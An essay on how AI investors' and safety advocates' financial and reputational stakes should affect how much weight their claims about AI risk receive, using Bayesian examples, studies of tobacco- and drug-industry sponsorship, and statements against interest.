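Much of a16z's interest in preempting state AI laws has nothing to do with extinction. *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (Johnston, 2026), written for a group that campaigns against AI companies, surveys 18 of the firm's investments, including AI companion apps and a site that hosts models for making deepfakes of real women. Johnston deliberately chose the worst cases. But state consumer-protection laws threaten companies like these more than rules about superintelligence do, so a16z would have a reason to fight state AI laws even if nobody worried about existential risk.

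Not all of these financial interests favor faster AI development. On the *All-In* podcast in October 2026, Horowitz said that OpenAI and Anthropic threaten almost anything an investor might own, according to a Chinese account by 鲍, in *AI泡沫破了吗？*. If he is right, slower progress at the leading laboratories might protect many of the software companies in Craft's portfolio, so Sacks's opposition to a slowdown could cost him money. Nvidia's interest is much clearer, because a slowdown that limited computing power would reduce its sales.

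### The 2% defense

Andreessen has an answer to people who think investors want AI for the profits. In his manifesto, he cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that creators of a technology capture only about 2% of the value it creates. Because the other 98% goes to everyone else, Andreessen calls innovation "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio".

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), Nordhaus compared profits with productivity growth in American business from 1948 to 2001 and estimated that innovators kept about 2.2% of the gains. Their share started at about 7% and shrank as competitors caught up. Economists widely accept that innovators keep only a small share. *Thoughts on Techno Optimism*, a collection of reading notes, includes a passage explaining that most of the benefit goes to others who spent nothing on the discovery, such as companies that copy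 it.

If AI goes well, most of the benefit will go to people who never invested in it, which is a good reason not to resent the investors. But if AI added $10 trillion of value, its creators' 2% share would still be $200 billion, and many people have slanted the truth for less money.

The 2% is also a share of the benefits only, and a company may bear an even smaller share of the harm. Suppose a new model would bring the world $1 trillion in benefits but has a 1% chance of causing $150 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1.5 trillion, so the world should turn it down. The developer expects to earn 2% of the benefits, or $20 billion. Because it can't lose more than its own value, say $1 trillion, its expected loss is only $10 billion.

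| | Expected benefit | Expected loss | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world | $1 trillion | $1.5 trillion | −$500 billion |
| The developer's owners | $20 billion | $10 billion | +$10 billion |

The owners would go ahead. Because they receive only a small share of a technology's benefits, they may build too little of it when it is harmless, which is why governments subsidize research. They also bear only a small share of any harm, so they may build too much when the technology is dangerous. We can't tell from Nordhaus's figure which kind of technology AI is.

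### Arguments and testimony

Readers don't need to know what Andreessen owns to check whether "AI is not alive" implies "AI has no goals", or whether a delay would cause more deaths than it prevents on a given set of numbers.

Other claims have to be taken on trust, so the speaker's interests matter. Huang's figure of zero for the chance of extinction by 2030 is a judgment, and most listeners can't repeat whatever reasoning led to it. Acharya says that laboratories aren't seeing true recursive self-improvement, and Horowitz said in October, as 鲍 reports it, that none of the four conditions for AI to improve itself out of control had been met. Both claims are about work that outsiders can't observe.

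An invented example shows how much. Suppose you think it equally likely that a technology is safe or dangerous, and you ask an expert with no stake in it. If it is safe, she will say so 90% of the time. If it is dangerous, she will mistakenly call it safe 20% of the time. Starting from even odds, the chance that it is safe once she has said so is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) = 82%

An expert who has invested in a technology might call it safe 95% of the time when it is safe and 80% of the time when it is not. If the chance that the technology is safe was 50% beforehand, his reassurance raises that chance only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.8) = 54%.

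| | No stake | Invested |
|---|---|---|
| Says "safe" when it is safe | 90% | 95% |
| Says "safe" when it is dangerous | 20% | 80% |
| Chance it is safe, after the expert says "safe" | 82% | 54% |
| Chance it is dangerous, after the expert says "dangerous" | 89% | 80% |

The investor is right more often than the other expert when the technology is safe. But his reassurance is weak evidence of safety because he would probably have given it even if the technology were dangerous. Still, 54% is slightly more than 50%, so it is also a mistake to treat an investor's praise of AI as evidence of danger.

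By the same calculation, someone who starts with the median AI researcher's estimate of a 5% chance of catastrophe would lower it to about 1.2% after hearing a dismissal from the expert without a stake, and to about 4.2% after hearing one from the investor.

Hearing from more investors adds less evidence than one might expect. If ten of them reached their opinions independently, their combined reassurance would raise the probability that they are right from 50% to 85%. But a16z's partners talk to one another, hold shares in the same companies and appear on the same podcasts, so ten of their opinions may provide little more evidence than one.

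None of this requires anybody to lie. Andreessen was enthusiastic about technology long before a16z owned any AI companies, and he probably invests in AI because he believes in it. But people who think AI is likely to end in disaster tend not to start AI funds, so listeners hear mostly from optimists even if every investor is sincere.

### What sponsorship does to research

The percentages in the example are made up, but medical researchers have measured something similar. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on whether passive smoking harms health (*Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*). Of the 31 reviews whose authors had links to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking isn't harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. The quality of the reviews didn't explain the difference.

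Passive smoking does cause disease, so these figures show how often each group called a dangerous thing safe, which was 94% for authors with industry links and 13% for the rest. Even if the linked authors always called harmless substances safe, their verdict of "safe" would raise a 50% probability that a substance is harmless only to 1 / (1 + 0.94), or 52%. The investor in the invented example is more reliable than these authors.

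Industry money has a much smaller effect on drug trials. Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers on the subject in a review for the Cochrane Collaboration, *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (2017). They found that studies funded by the manufacturer were 27% more likely to report that a drug or device worked, and 34% more likely to reach a favorable conclusion overall. If half of independent studies reached favorable conclusions, about two-thirds of manufacturer-funded studies would.

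A likely reason for the gap is that a trial produces data that a regulator may check, whereas someone writing a review can choose which studies to believe. Forecasts about AI are more like reviews. Huang did not have to test his 0% against any data or show how he arrived at it.

The comparison has limits. Tobacco companies recruited scientists to create doubt about harm they had good evidence of, and nothing suggests that Huang or Andreessen privately believes AI will kill everyone. Tobacco companies' links to scientists were also often hidden, while a16z's business is well known. Drug companies may get better results partly because they choose promising drugs to test. And researchers can count errors about passive smoking because they now know the answer. Nobody yet knows the answer for AI, so we can't measure how much to discount investors' opinions. The studies still give us a reason to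 discount them, and to do so more when the speaker offers less that can be checked.

Public notices don't resolve this conflict of interest. a16z's standard disclaimer, which appears under the podcast episode *Why It's Time to Be A Techno-Optimist* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023), tells readers not to rely on the firm's posts when evaluating investments. The firm adds that it acts "in its own financial interest" on crypto tokens. It has no similar sentence about AI policy, though one would help ordinary readers of the manifesto.

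### The people who warn

Andreessen applies the test to his opponents. In his June 2023 essay he writes that AI safety experts "are paid to be doomers" and that their statements "should be processed appropriately". He is right, because a researcher whose salary comes from a grant to reduce existential risk has a financial reason not to conclude that there is none. If such a researcher said "dangerous" 95% of the time when it was true and 80% of the time when it was false, a warning would raise the probability of danger from 50% to 54%, the same amount by which the investor's reassurance lowered it.

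The donors who pay for this research have more complicated interests. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, and Dustin Moskovitz also invested early. An AI boom makes both of them richer, so they act against their financial interest when they pay people to call for a halt, but they may serve it when they fund work that favors careful laboratories over careless ones. Anthropic's founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If much of that goes to safety groups, those groups' funding will depend on the share price of a company they are supposed to criticize.

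Anthropic itself had an unusually large financial stake in public opinion of AI during the autumn. On November 19 it raised about $81 billion by selling 980 million shares at $83 each, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Amodei had published his call to slow down two months earlier.

Suspicious readers see the warnings as advertising, because saying that a product might take over the world implies that it is very good. Lennard (2026) raises this possibility in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, and also argues that talk of extinction lets executives avoid discussing harms that people already complain about, such as data centers, just as opposition to them was growing. But Lennard also mentions that AI stocks fell in the days after the warnings. If the warnings had lowered Anthropic's share price by 1%,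 the company would have raised $800 million less. An executive who wanted to advertise before a share sale could have talked about cures for cancer instead.

A warning can still raise a company's value if investors expect the resulting rules to hurt its rivals more. Karpf objected that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A limit on everyone's speed would protect its lead, and investors who understood this might have paid more for the shares. So Amodei's warnings are only partly against his interest. They deserve more weight than Huang's reassurance, but less than they would from someone who had sold all their shares.

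Sacks applied the same reasoning to a narrower warning. In October, Anthropic wrote that an AI worm (a program that spreads on its own between machines) might use small models to attack smart-home devices. Sacks said on *All-In* that this was another psychological operation against open models, and that it came just as customers were moving from large models to small ones. He considered small models the safest kind because they aren't capable enough to turn into a new species.

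Sacks's point about timing is fair, since Anthropic sells large models and would like people to distrust small ones. But his own firm invests in software companies that would like cheap models, so the two interests roughly cancel out. His argument also doesn't address the warning. Computer worms have caused billions of dollars of damage without any intelligence, and a small model could help one spread without being anything like a new species. Security researchers can test this on an isolated network without trusting either Sacks or Anthropic.

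### Investors who worry and skeptics who don't invest

Some AI investors don't dismiss the risk, so a financial stake does not by itself determine a person's opinion. Point Nine, which also invests in AI, endorses everything in Andreessen's essay about the benefits but insists in its rejoinder that "we must take AI risk seriously". In April 2023 Ian Hogarth, who had invested in dozens of AI startups, called in the *Financial Times* for a slowdown in what he described as a race to "God-like AI". The British government then chose him to lead its work on AI safety.

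Vinod Khosla, whose firm was the first venture investor in OpenAI, is a less clear case. In March 2024 he asked Andreessen on X whether he would have open-sourced the Manhattan Project. Khosla evidently thought powerful AI too dangerous to give away. But OpenAI kept its best models closed, and Andreessen's firm, a16z, had invested in companies that released theirs, so each man's position suited his investments. In an essay that September, *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?*, Khosla called the risks real but manageable and worried more about China. His example shows that a large investor can admit there is a danger, but he was not arguing against his own financial interest.

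Some people who doubt the risk have little to gain from doubting it. The psychologist Steven Pinker doesn't run an AI fund, and neither does Alan Jacobs, who criticized Andreessen's essay while agreeing that extinction is implausible. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who once sold an AI startup to Uber, has long argued that language models are unreliable and overpraised. In *AI Risk ≠ AGI Risk* (2023), he worried less about superintelligence than about mediocre AI that people trust too much. Marcus wants strict regulation, so his doubts can't be an attempt to protect the industry.

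Because such skeptics exist, nobody can dismiss doubt about extinction as something investors made up, though that doesn't show the doubt is correct. In his open letter to Pinker, Alexander finds that Pinker has repeatedly doubted further progress since 2019. In 2022 Pinker guessed that larger models would keep failing simple problems, such as counting the trophies on a table after somebody adds one. The next model solved that problem. In 2023 he said he doubted that AI would "improve exponentially", and METR has since measured roughly exponential improvement.

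Pinker had no shares to protect when he made these mistakes, but he has written best-selling books arguing that the world is getting better and that pessimists exaggerate. Marcus has built much of his public reputation on pointing out the failures of language models. Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, so he has a reputation at stake on the other side. Federal filings don't require people to disclose these stakes, but pride can distort judgment as much as money does.

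These cases also cover only a handful of well-known people. Measuring how strongly investment affects opinion would require surveying many investors and comparing them with similar people who hold no AI shares. Even then, it would be hard to tell whether investing had changed the investors' opinions or their opinions had led them to invest.

### When people speak against their interest

Courts give extra weight to a statement that harms the person who makes it, and the invented example shows why. For a reader who starts at even odds, the probability that the investor is right is only 54% when he says "safe" but 80% when he says "dangerous", because he would so rarely say "dangerous" if it weren't true.

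When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company, although he expected this to cost him shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later changed its policy and let him keep them. His refusal is unusually clear evidence that he was sincere, but he could still be wrong about when superhuman AI will arrive.

In a survey by AI Impacts, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. This is also partly a statement against interest, since people who build AI for a living would rather not be endangering everyone. But only about 15% of those invited took part, and worried researchers may have been more likely to respond. AI Impacts has also received money from donors concerned about existential risk.

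Andreessen accepts that people will use AI to do terrible things, and Sacks compared Anthropic's Mythos to a cyber weapon. Both men would profit from fewer rules, so these admissions are better evidence than their reassurances. But the admissions are about misuse, and neither man has made a similar one about losing control of AI.

Investors can also reply that they would die in an AI catastrophe like everybody else. An asbestos manufacturer could keep his family away from the dust, but Andreessen couldn't protect his from a hostile superintelligence. This gives investors a reason most industries lack to judge the risk correctly.

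Investors' own risk of dying offsets their financial incentives less than it might seem. Suppose a billionaire would pay $1 billion to escape a 10% chance of death. At that rate, avoiding a tenth of a percentage point of risk is worth $10 million to him. If weakening a safety rule would earn him $200 million and raise the chance of extinction by a tenth of a point, his gain would far exceed the value he places on the added risk, even if he values his life very highly. Everyone else would bear the same added risk, which amounts to 8.3 million expected deaths, and receive none of the $200 million.

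An investor may also never weigh his financial gain against the risk. His opinion alone will barely affect whether a catastrophe happens, but it will affect his investments, his friendships and how he feels about his work, so he has little reason to question a belief that suits him. People can hold such beliefs even when they are in danger themselves, as the many tobacco executives who smoked seem to have done.

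The reply does rule out the possibility that investors secretly expect AI to kill everyone and want to get rich first. Venture funds typically take ten years or more to pay out, and someone who expected everyone to be dead by then would have little reason to raise one.
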